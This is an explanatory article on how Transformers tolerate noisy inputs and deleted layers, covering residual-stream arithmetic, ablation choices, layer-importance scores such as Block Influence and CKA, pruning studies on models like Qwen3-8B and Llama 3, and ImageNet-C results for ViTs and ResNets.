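# How Transformers withstand noisy inputs and missing layers, and how scale and depth change this

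## The parts of a Transformer and the two kinds of damage

A Transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of vectors through a stack of similarly built layers and turns the result into a prediction. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation, and it is now standard in language models and common in image classifiers. Trained Transformers withstand a fair amount of damage. An image classifier often still labels a dog correctly in a blurred photograph, and a language model usually gives a sensible answer to a misspelled question. More surprisingly, deleting an entire layer from a trained model, without retraining it, often barely changes its accuracy, though it can also make accuracy collapse, depending on the layer, the model and the task.

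### Tokens and patches

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two models that use a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A language model then replaces each token with a learned vector, called the token's embedding.

Images need a different first step. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each picture into square patches and treated each patch as a word. A 384 by 384 pixel picture gives 576 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns each patch's raw pixel values into a vector, and the model adds a position embedding, a second learned vector that marks where the patch was in the picture. The rest of their Vision Transformer (ViT) is an almost unmodified language Transformer.

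Noise affects image and text inputs differently, even before the first layer. Sensor noise slightly changes every patch vector in an image. A typing error can split a familiar word into several odd fragments, so a single wrong letter may replace one vector with three others and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

### Inside a layer

Each layer has an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens that token can draw on, then takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens. In most language models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, while in ViT every patch can draw on every other. The MLP sublayer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.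 In the smallest ViT, the first matrix expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, and the second reduces it back to 768.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out how the halves fit together. In slightly simplified notation, with $h$ for the vectors that enter the layer:

$$a = \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad h' = h + a$$

$$m = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h')), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + m$$

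The running vector $h$ is called the residual stream. Each of the two sublayers computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. Interpretability researchers usually cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) for this view.

Norm rescales a token's vector to a standard size. In pre-layer normalization, it acts on the copy that goes into the sublayer, while the stream itself passes on unscaled. The 2017 design instead normalized the sum after each addition, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) note in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that pre-layer normalization is by far the more common among leading models. ViT uses it too. Some language models run the two sublayers side by side, both working from the same $h$, which changes little in what follows.

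Applied over and over, the equations collapse into one sum. If $h_0$ is the embedding and the model has $L$ layers, then

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l).$$

### Why a layer can go missing at all

Deleting layer $s$ from a trained model means dropping $a_s$ and $m_s$ from that sum, so that $h_{s+1} = h_s$. Every later layer still receives a vector of the right width, and Norm brings it to the expected size. An experimenter can also remove only the attention sublayer or only the MLP sublayer by dropping just its term.

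A plain stack without residual connections has no such term to leave out, because its output is $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$. Removing $f_2$ means feeding the output of $f_1$ directly into $f_3$, which is impossible if the widths differ. For their comparison in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) therefore had to build a 15-layer version of VGG, a well-known image classifier, with 128 channels in every layer so that any one layer could be removed. Removing any single layer reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to chance, because the next layer received inputs unlike any it was trained on.

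That the sum remains defined does not make it correct. Deletion has a direct effect, the loss of $a_s + m_s$, and an indirect one, because every later sublayer now computes its own term from an altered stream. Writing a bar over the quantities in the damaged model, the total change is

$$h_L - \bar{h}_L = (a_s + m_s) + \sum_{l>s} \big[(a_l + m_l) - (\bar{a}_l + \bar{m}_l)\big].$$

The second part can shrink the first or amplify it, and the equations alone don't settle which. That is why people run the experiment.

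They do give some reason to expect late layers to matter less. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) gives the usual explanation that every output enters the stream with a weight of one while the stream grows with depth, so each layer's share shrinks. In an idealized case, $k$ sublayers have each added a vector of equal length, all at right angles to one another. The stream's length is then proportional to $\sqrt{k}$, and the next addition is only $1/\sqrt{k}$ as long as the stream it joins, or one eighth after 64 sublayers. Training could offset this by giving late layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most training runs use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which works against it. Even so, a short vector can carry information the output depends on, so size is only a hint of a layer's importance.

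The plain sum is no longer universal. DeepSeek's paper *mHC* (2025) describes the residual connection as ubiquitous over the past decade and then modifies it, and *DeepSeek-V4* adopts the modification. The stream becomes four parallel streams, stacked in a matrix $X$ that follows the rule

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l).$$

Here $F_l$ is the usual computation, $A_l$ forms its input from the streams, $C_l$ distributes its output across them, and $B_l$ mixes the streams using a matrix of non-negative weights whose rows and columns each sum to one. Dropping the $F_l$ term leaves the mixture $B_l X_l$, whereas in the ordinary design it would leave the stream unchanged. An experimenter therefore has to decide whether to remove $B_l$ as well.

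Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, departs further. According to Kimi, it uses Attention Residuals, which select among earlier representations instead of accumulating them uniformly. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains the motive: under the ordinary rule a model can learn what each sublayer writes, but cannot choose which earlier writes to emphasize. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula for the full version, in which the input to layer $l$ is

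$$\sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i} v_i,$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, the other $v_i$ are earlier layers' outputs, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ come from a softmax and therefore sum to one. Removing an earlier layer from this average raises the weights on all the others. Results from models with the plain sum do not carry over to such designs automatically.

### What the model outputs, and how it learned to

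An image classifier has to turn several hundred patch vectors into one label. To do this, Dosovitskiy and colleagues borrowed the class token, or CLS token, from the language model BERT. It is one extra learned vector, the same for every image, that the model places in front of the patches. Every layer processes it along with the patches, and after the last layer the classifier's final step uses only the CLS vector. A patch can therefore affect the label only if attention sublayers carry its information to the CLS token, directly or through other patches.

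A language model predicts the next token at every position. It multiplies the final normalized stream by an output matrix and converts the result into a probability for each entry in the vocabulary. Belrose and colleagues treat each layer as a small revision of a running guess at the next token. Unlike the classifier, a language model writing text appends each token it picks to its input before predicting the next, so a mistake made under damage becomes part of the input for every later prediction.

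Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns a broad task from a very large dataset, such as predicting the next token across trillions of tokens or labelling millions of images. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a smaller dataset closer to the intended use. For ViT, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced the pretrained final step with a new one for the new set of classes and trained the model again. Experimenters normally delete layers after both stages.

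### Four things that "scale" can mean

"Larger models are more robust" is vague, because a model can be larger in several ways. Width is the number of coordinates in the residual stream, depth is the number of layers, and the parameter count is the number of learned values. The amount of training data is part of the model's history and cannot be determined from its architecture.

In the standard design, depth and width determine the parameter count. With width $d$, attention uses four matrices of size $d \times d$, and an MLP sublayer that expands the vector fourfold uses two matrices of $4d^2$ entries each. Each layer therefore has about $12d^2$ parameters, so the total grows in proportion to the depth and to the square of the width. For the smallest ViT, with 12 layers and width 768, this gives an estimate of 85 million parameters, and the true figure is 86 million.

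| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 12 | 768 | 86 million |
| ViT-Large | 24 | 1,024 | 307 million |
| ViT-Huge | 32 | 1,280 | 632 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 4,096 | 284 billion (13 billion active) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 7,168 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion active) |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 7,168 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion active) |

Depth, width and parameter count grow together within each family, so comparing ViT-Base with ViT-Huge cannot show whether depth or width caused a difference. The recent language models split the MLP sublayer into many "experts" and use only a few for any token, so their total and active parameter counts differ greatly. These models also show that depth, width, parameter count and training data don't always grow together. Kimi K3 is the same width as DeepSeek-V4-Pro but 1.5 times as deep, according to Kimi's model card.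 DeepSeek trained its two models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, although one has more than five times as many parameters as the other.

The benefit of a larger model also depends on the amount of pretraining data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained ViTs on collections of 1.3 million, 14 million and 303 million images. ViT-Large did worse than ViT-Base on the smallest collection and about the same on the middle one. The full benefit of the bigger models appeared only with the largest collection.

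Few studies vary one quantity while holding the others fixed. For language models, Csordás and colleagues ran regressions on the benchmark scores of 132 openly available base models and found that depth predicted performance even after they controlled for other aspects of scale. This is a correlation among models that also differ in many other ways. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) varied width and depth separately in an experiment on a related question, whether random tokens mixed into the training text make training break down. At a fixed 10 layers, widening the model from 1,024 to 4,096 had little effect on how often runs failed. At a fixed width of 2,048, going from 5 to 35 layers made training much less stable, and the deepest model failed in 15% of runs with only 5% noise. Neither study tested noise in the input of a finished model, but their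 results are a good reason to distinguish width from depth rather than call both "size".

### Damage to the input and damage to the model

If $f$ is the trained model and $x$ a clean input, input noise means computing $f(x + \delta)$, where $\delta$ might be blur, grain or a typing error. For text, the plus sign loosely stands for any edit. An adversarial perturbation also changes the input, but an attacker computes it to cause a mistake, so it tests the worst case. Damage to the model means computing $\tilde f(x)$, where $\tilde f$ is the model with a layer removed or its weights disturbed.

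Robustness to noisy inputs and robustness to missing layers should arguably go together. Whether the input is noisy or layer $s$ is missing, layer $s+1$ receives a stream that is somewhat off from what it would have been. A model whose later layers correct such errors ought to withstand both.

The argument has gaps, though. Input noise enters at $h_0$, so every layer can help correct it, while only the layers above $s$ can respond to the deletion of layer $s$. Training data also contains plenty of blurred photographs and misspelled words, so a model can learn to deal with them, but ordinary training never includes a run with a layer missing. Finally, a deleted layer may have done work that no other layer does, in which case its result is missing and the later layers have no error to correct.

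### From residual image networks to Transformers

The practice of deleting layers from trained networks is slightly older than the paper that made it famous. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, worked with highway networks, in which a learned gate $T$, between 0 and 1, blends a layer's output with its input:

$$y = H(x)\,T(x) + x\,(1 - T(x)).$$

They started training with the gates nearly closed, so each layer at first mostly copied its input. They wondered whether the finished network still amounted to a much shallower one, so they forced the gates of one layer at a time to zero. In a 50-layer network trained on handwritten digits, the error rose significantly when they shut off any of the early layers, but shutting off any one of layers 15 to 45 seemed to have little effect.

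Veit and colleagues did the same a year later to ordinary residual networks, which have no gates. Their CIFAR-10 network had 110 layers in 54 removable blocks. Deleting any single block made no noticeable difference, except for a few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, which had a modest effect. After they deleted ten blocks at once, the error rate was still only around 0.2. They had not dropped any layers during training, and they attributed the network's tolerance to the many paths of different lengths that residual connections create through it.

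Transformers have the same connections, so the experiment can be run on them too. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) ran it on ViTs in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* and found that they could remove any one layer except the first without much loss. Two years later, Belrose and colleagues deleted each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B, an open language model, in turn, and again only the first was crucial. They believed they were the first to repeat Veit's experiment in Transformers, overlooking the work on ViTs.

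Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested the same family of models on corrupted images. Models pretrained on more images classified corrupted images more accurately, but lost more accuracy when several layers were missing. Bigger ViTs tolerated missing layers better, and they also did better on corrupted images if the pretraining set was large enough. Whether the two kinds of tolerance rise together may therefore depend on which of the four kinds of scale is growing. To explain the effect of pretraining data, Bhojanapalli and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model with more pretraining makes fuller use of its layers. If so, being able to remove layers with little loss of accuracy is partly a sign that training left some of the model's capacity unused.

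## How robustness is measured, and how the test changes the answer

An experimenter comparing models must choose how to damage them and how to score the result. These choices can change which of two models looks more robust and which layers look dispensable.

### Corrupted images

The standard image test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including sensor noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Each corruption has five levels of severity, because a corruption can be harmless when weak and ruinous when strong. Experimenters measure the error rate of a classifier that has not trained on these corruptions, first on the clean photographs and then at each of the 75 combinations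 of corruption and severity.

Fog is harder to see through than a change in brightness, so raw error rates are not comparable across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. With $E_{s,c}$ for the error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

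Averaged over the 15 corruptions, ResNet-50, a residual network, scores 76.7 on a scale where AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50 also makes far fewer mistakes on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%), so it would score better on corrupted ones even if the corruptions hurt both networks equally. A second version of the formula subtracts each network's clean error from every term before dividing. On that measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found a negligible difference between AlexNet and the ResNets.

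The relative drop, which is the fall in a score divided by the undamaged score, also separates a model's resistance to damage from its undamaged performance. Suppose noise takes one classifier from 90% to 70% accuracy and another from 75% to 60%. The first is still more accurate on noisy images, but it has lost 22% of its original accuracy, while the second has lost 20%. Someone choosing a classifier for a foggy road should want the higher absolute score, but studying whether a design resists noise also requires the relative drop, particularly since Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that models that rank higher on clean images generally rank higher on corrupted ones too.

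The drop also depends on where the floor is. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) subtract the accuracy $r$ of random guessing first:

$$\text{corrected drop} = 1 - \frac{\max(A_{\text{damaged}} - r,\ 0)}{A_{\text{intact}} - r}.$$

In one experiment, removing a quarter of Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, lowered its accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU from 65.1% to 44.1%, a relative drop of 32%. But MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. Subtracting that from both scores makes the relative drop 52%.

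### Taking a layer out

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) use a typical procedure for testing layer removal in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They run the intact model on a million tokens of text and record its predictions. Then they skip one layer, run the same text again and compare the predictions, restoring each layer before skipping the next.

Skipping a layer amounts to setting its output to zero, and as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. The usual alternatives are the component's mean output over many inputs, or its output on some other, randomly chosen input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a component's output into a mean and a variation around it:

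$$u(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

Zeroing a layer's output removes both the mean and $\delta(x)$, while inserting the mean removes only $\delta(x)$. If a layer adds nearly the same large vector to every token, the later layers were trained with that vector present. Zeroing the layer may then severely degrade the model's output, even though the vector carried no information about the input.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to measure how much of the damage comes from this kind of disruption, which they call spoofing because the inserted value passes misleading information to later layers. They distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information about the input. To separate the two, they search for the constant that does the least damage. Any constant deletes all the information the component had about the input, so any damage that zero or the mean causes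 beyond that minimum must come from spoofing.

One test used GPT-2 small on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives someone an apple, and the model has to supply "John". The components tested were MLP sublayers and attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant caused 11% of the damage that zeroing it caused, and 33% of the damage from replacing it with its mean. Most of the damage from zeroing therefore came from spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later layers, at least for small components on a narrow task.

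The choice of replacement matters less if the aim is only to rank components. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first layer's MLP sublayer ranked as the most important part of GPT-2 small for recalling facts, whether the test used zeros, means or swaps between paired inputs, although the size of the effect varied. The choice matters much more when the experimenter replaces most of the model. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), removing a chosen set of components gave results within seven points of each other under all three replacements. Keeping only that set and replacing everything else preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with outputs from other inputs. The paper attributes the inflated result for zeros to the removal of components that normally push against the prediction.

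Replacing a whole layer's output with zero produces a shallower model that someone could run. This makes it the right way to test whether the layer can be removed, though it is a poor measure of how much information the layer supplies.

### Swapping and copying layers

Two other interventions keep the number of layers the same. A layer swap exchanges the positions of two layers. Copying replaces one layer's weights with another's, so the copied layer runs twice and the replaced layer doesn't run at all.

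Two neighbouring layers add updates $g_1$ and $g_2$ to a stream $x$. The last column of the table shows the result in the simple case where neither update depends on whether the other has already been added.

| Intervention | Stream afterwards | Simple case |
|---|---|---|
| None | $x + g_1(x) + g_2(x + g_1(x))$ | $x + g_1 + g_2$ |
| Remove layer 1 | $x + g_2(x)$ | $x + g_2$ |
| Swap the layers | $x + g_2(x) + g_1(x + g_2(x))$ | $x + g_1 + g_2$ |
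| Copy layer 2 over layer 1 | $x + g_2(x) + g_2(x + g_2(x))$ | $x + 2g_2$ |

In the simple case, swapping the two layers changes nothing, however large their updates are. Removal loses $g_1$, and copying loses the difference between $g_1$ and $g_2$. So a harmless swap is evidence that the layers' order doesn't matter, but not that either layer can be removed. Copying one of two identical layers over the other would also change nothing, but removing one might still hurt performance because the output depends on applying the update twice.

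### Comparing the outputs

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text of $N$ tokens. If $p_t$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position $t$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t\Big).$$

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so percentage changes in perplexity are not proportional to changes in loss. A 9% rise in perplexity means about 0.09 more loss per token, while a 490% rise means about 1.8 more.

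KL divergence compares the damaged model with the intact one, and the text's actual continuation plays no part. With $p$ for the intact model's probabilities over the vocabulary and $q$ for the damaged model's,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. Top-1 agreement is a cruder measure, the share of positions at which both models give the same token the highest probability. Hendrycks and Dietterich use a similar measure for images in their second benchmark, ImageNet-P, where they count how often a classifier's label changes across slightly altered versions of one photograph.

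These measures can give conflicting results for a single prediction. Suppose the intact model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.1, and the damaged one gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.23, so the damage had an effect, but both models still rank "dog" first, so top-1 agreement is still perfect. If the next word in the text happens to be "cat", the damaged model even has the lower loss. Lad and colleagues call top-1 agreement "relative accuracy", which is easy to misread because a damaged model that corrects one of the original's mistakes scores worse on it.

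### Scores that involve no removal

Removing every layer in turn is slow, so researchers often estimate a layer's importance from how much it changes the stream. The best-known estimate is Block Influence, which Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ShortGPT*. It is one minus the cosine similarity between the stream before and after the layer, averaged over tokens:

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+1}\|}\right].$$

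Suppose the stream has just two coordinates and a layer turns $(3, 4)$ into $(4, 3)$. Both vectors have length 5, and their dot product is $3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3 = 24$, so their cosine similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$. The score, one minus the cosine similarity, is only 0.04, even though the layer added $(1, -1)$, which is 28% as long as the original vector. A layer that doubled $(3, 4)$ to $(6, 8)$ would score zero.

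Men and colleagues shorten a model by running unlabelled text through it, computing the score for every layer, and deleting the layers with the lowest scores. *Prune&Comp* (2025) uses the same score without the "one minus", so there a high value marks a layer as redundant. Scores therefore can't be compared across papers without checking which version each one uses.

The score tends to favour deleting late layers because their updates are small relative to the stream. In the idealized stream described earlier, the update that follows 64 others scores only about 0.008, whatever information it carries. Men and colleagues themselves note that pre-layer normalization makes a layer's input and output more alike.

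Hinostroza and colleagues proved that removing a layer with a low score can destroy a model's accuracy. For any dataset of distinct inputs and any score, however small, they construct a Transformer that answers every item correctly, but answers every item wrongly once its lowest-scoring layer, which has that score, is removed. That layer makes a slight change that later layers amplify. Something similar happens in practice. Layer 16 of the open language model OLMo has a low score, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets.

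They also compared the score with the actual change in accuracy for the 28 middle layers of three models. The correlation was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo, where −1 would indicate a perfect guide. This tested the score on the harder cases, because they had left out the first two and last two layers, which are so obviously important that including them would probably have made the score look better. *SimDiff* (2026) likewise reports that selecting layers by cosine distance alone can lead to collapse in some architectures. The score's advantage is speed. Hinostroza and colleagues took about 9 minutes to choose a quarter of Llama 3 8B's layers to remove using the cosine score, and 4.6 hours using measured accuracy.

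Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares the representations at two layers in a different way. The experimenter runs the same inputs through the model, subtracts the average vector at each layer, and tabulates the dot product of every pair of inputs. If $K_i$ and $K_j$ are the resulting tables for layers $i$ and $j$, then linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the tables:

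$$\mathrm{CKA}(i,j) = \frac{\langle K_i, K_j\rangle}{\|K_i\|\,\|K_j\|}.$$

A value of 1 means the two layers arrange the inputs in the same pattern, up to an overall scale, but the computation between them may still have been necessary. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that late layers in Vision Transformers barely change the image patches but rapidly change the CLS token, which determines the label. Averaging the similarity over all tokens would therefore make those layers look much less important than they are.

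### Four layers out of 12, or out of 80

Removing 4 layers takes out a third of a 12-layer model but a twentieth of an 80-layer model. Taking out a third of the 80-layer model would mean removing about 27 layers.

The choice of test can reverse the result. Suppose a 12-layer model loses 3% of its original score for each missing layer, an 80-layer model loses 1%, and these losses add up. With 4 layers removed from each, the shallow model loses 12% and the deep one 4%, so depth seems to help. With a third of the layers removed from each, the shallow model again loses 12%, but the deep one loses about 27%, so depth seems to hurt. Under these assumptions, the deep model does better on both tests only if its loss per layer is less than 15% of the shallow model's. Between 15% and 100%, it does better when the same number of layers is removed from each model but worse when the same fraction is removed.

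Removing a fixed number of layers tests whether a model survives a fault of a given size, while removing a fixed fraction tests how much of its depth it could do without. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared ViTs at equal numbers of missing blocks, but six blocks are half of ViT-Base and less than a fifth of ViT-Huge. Some of the larger models' apparent tolerance may therefore come from losing a smaller share of their blocks. Men and colleagues instead removed about a quarter of each model's layers, which meant 10 of 40 for Llama 2 13B.

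The damage from removing several layers isn't the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, because each removal changes what the remaining layers receive. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, removing one well-chosen layer raised perplexity by 2.5%, and removing five raised it by 45%. The damage to GPT-2 Medium also grows faster than the number of missing layers. Testing a range of removals is therefore more informative than testing only one number of missing layers. The result also depends on how the experimenter picks the layers. Bhojanapalli and colleagues drew 25 random sets for each number of missing blocks, always keeping the first block, and reported the average and the range. This measures typical damage. To find out how much of the model is dispensable, an experimenter would instead search for the set whose removal does the least harm.

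### Two tests that disagree in one model and tie in another

In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) measured how much the choice of test affects which layers people remove. To find the replacement distance between layers $i$ and $j$, Garcia overwrote layer $i$ with a copy of layer $j$, measured the KL divergence from the intact model, did the same in the other direction and kept the larger value. Interchange distance is the KL divergence after the two layers are swapped. Both need only unlabelled text. Garcia then removed the layers that looked redundant under each distance, without retraining, and measured perplexity on 5,000 words from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

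The table shows the percentage rise in perplexity after removing one, three or five layers from Qwen3-8B (36 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers).

| Guide to removal | Qwen, 1 | Qwen, 3 | Qwen, 5 | Llama, 1 | Llama, 3 | Llama, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange distance | 2.5 | 10.2 | 45.4 | 9.2 | 40.3 | 85.0 |
| Replacement distance | 11.2 | 48.1 | 116.5 | 9.2 | 39.1 | 84.7 |
| Block Influence | 2.5 | 20.3 | 259.8 | 24.1 | 489.5 | 764.7 |
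| Random choice | 6.6 | 17.2 | – | 20.2 | 40.4 | 142.1 |

Removing three layers from Qwen3-8B did nearly five times as much damage when the layers were chosen by replacement distance as when they were chosen by interchange distance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of measure made no difference. Garcia links this to the replacement distances in each model. In Llama, 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs had a replacement distance below 0.05, so there were many good candidates for removal by that measure. In Qwen, none of the 102 pairs Garcia tested had a replacement distance below 0.10. Why two models of similar size differ so much remains an open question.

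CKA was a poor guide to which layers to remove from Qwen3-8B. Removing layer 7, which CKA selected, raised perplexity by 9.6%, while removing layer 17, which interchange distance selected, raised it by 2.5%. Removing the randomly chosen layer raised it by 6.6%, so CKA did worse than random choice for this one removal. With three layers removed, perplexity rose by 24.3% using CKA and 10.2% using interchange distance.

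The interchange figures for three and five layers in Qwen come from a variant that confines removals to layers 15 to 21. Spreading out the removals raised the damage from removing three layers to 15.3%, barely less than with the random choice. In Llama, a random set of three layers did as well as either distance, so their tie there is little evidence for either. Block Influence failed in Llama by selecting layers 2, 3 and 5, whereas Men and colleagues had found the redundancy of Llama 2 7B mostly in its middle and later layers. This failure may not carry over to other models or other ways of computing the score.

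In Garcia's data, replacement distance tracked the damage from removal more closely than interchange distance did across neighbouring pairs in Qwen3-8B, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.62, yet it chose worse layers to remove. A rank correlation reflects the whole list, while someone deleting three layers uses only the few lowest entries, so a score can order most layers well and still get those few wrong. Garcia also finds that the gap between the two distances grows as Pythia models train, so a conclusion drawn from one checkpoint may not hold for a later one.

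### The text and the objective

Even when layer removal is the only intervention, which layers look redundant depends on what the shortened model has to do. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed 7 or 9 layers from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They chose the layers using two "calibration configurations", each consisting of an objective and a dataset. The first aimed for low perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, and the second aimed to keep right answers more likely than wrong ones on commonsense questions. They tried seven search methods with each configuration, from ranking the layers once to evolutionary search.

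Searches that aimed for low perplexity removed runs of neighbouring layers in the middle and later part of the model, while those that aimed for correct answers removed more widely scattered layers. Perplexity and accuracy diverged most strikingly in Qwen3 8B when the simplest search removed 9 layers. Average perplexity was 16 in the intact model, 32 when the removed layers had been chosen for perplexity, and about 54,000 when they had been chosen for answers. Yet the two reduced models had nearly the same accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks, at 54.7% and 53.3% respectively.

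The two shortened models had similar accuracies, but both had lost more than half of the intact model's margin over guessing. The intact model scored 74.1%, while guessing on this mix of two-option and four-option questions would give about 37.5%.

Kim and colleagues conclude that redundancy depends on the calibration configuration and is not a fixed property of the model. Their evidence is strong for the choice of layers and for perplexity, but weaker for accuracy, because changing the configuration moved average accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while changing the search method moved it by up to 7.5. They also changed the objective and the data together and used a single random seed, so their experiment can't show whether the objective or the data matters.

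Hinostroza and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the calibration data. They always chose which layers to remove by measured accuracy, but they varied the calibration set and then tested each shortened Llama 3 8B on the same eight benchmarks. Average accuracy was 65.0% after calibrating on a mixture of those benchmarks' training questions, 63.2% with ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and only 50.2% with C4. The effect of removing a single layer also depends on the data. Without layer 14, OLMo lost about 41% of its accuracy on a mathematics dataset and about 1% on a programming dataset.

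### What a claim of redundancy has to specify

The claim that layer 17 of Qwen3-8B is redundant can be tested only once the intervention, the text and the score are specified. One testable version is that skipping the layer, with every other layer in place and no retraining, raises perplexity on 5,000 words of WikiText-2 by 2.5%. This version doesn't cover the effect on arithmetic, or the effect of skipping layer 18 as well. A claim about several layers must also include their number, the model's total depth, and the method and data used to choose them.

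A robustness claim should say whether the model was retrained, because retraining can erase the differences that other test choices create. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B's layers and briefly fine-tuned it, even choosing the layers at random performed competitively. When they removed half the layers, the choice mattered again. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100, the fine-tuned model scored 42 when the layers were chosen by measured accuracy, 31 when chosen by cosine score, and 21 when chosen at random.

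## Benchmark comparisons on corrupted images

Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested ViTs and ResNets on ImageNet-C and found that bigger ViTs do better on corrupted images, given enough pretraining data. Newer measurements support this within some model families, but across families, parameter count alone is a poor guide to robustness.

### Size and pretraining data together

The 2021 comparison covered ViT-Base, ViT-Large and ViT-Huge, along with five ResNets. In names such as ViT-B/16, the number is the patch width in pixels. In ResNet-101x3, 101 is the number of layers and 3 multiplies the number of channels.

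The models came from earlier work at Google and had been pretrained on ImageNet (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (12.8 million) or JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of about 300 million images. All of them were then fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Bhojanapalli and colleagues added four corruptions to the usual 15, so each score below is an average over 95 combinations of corruption and severity. The table gives percentage accuracy on corrupted images for each pretraining set.

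| Model | Parameters | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 52.2 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 49.3 | 70.0 | 76.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 million | – | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| ResNet-50x1 | 23 million | 46.1 | 53.0 | 51.3 |
| ResNet-101x1 | 45 million | 50.2 | 58.1 | 59.0 |
| ResNet-50x3 | 207 million | 51.1 | 59.9 | 64.2 |
| ResNet-101x3 | 401 million | 53.4 | 63.1 | 69.2 |
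| ResNet-152x4 | 965 million | 54.5 | 65.3 | 73.4 |

When pretrained on the smallest dataset, the larger ViT did worse than the smaller one, while the ResNets improved steadily as they got larger. With 12.8 million pretraining images, ViT-B/16 matched a ResNet with 11 times its parameters. With 300 million images, ViT-L/16 beat that ResNet by almost three points.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that ViTs pretrained on little data are less robust than ResNets of comparable size. In their results, this holds for ViT-L/16 but not for ViT-B/16, which scored higher than ResNet-101x1 and ResNet-50x3, the nearest smaller and larger ResNets.

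More data also did little for small models. Going from 12.8 million to 300 million images added 7.6 points for ViT-H/14 and 8.1 for the largest ResNet, but only 1.9 for ViT-B/16, and the smallest ResNet got slightly worse. The two datasets also differ in their labels and sources, so the gains may not come from the number of images alone.

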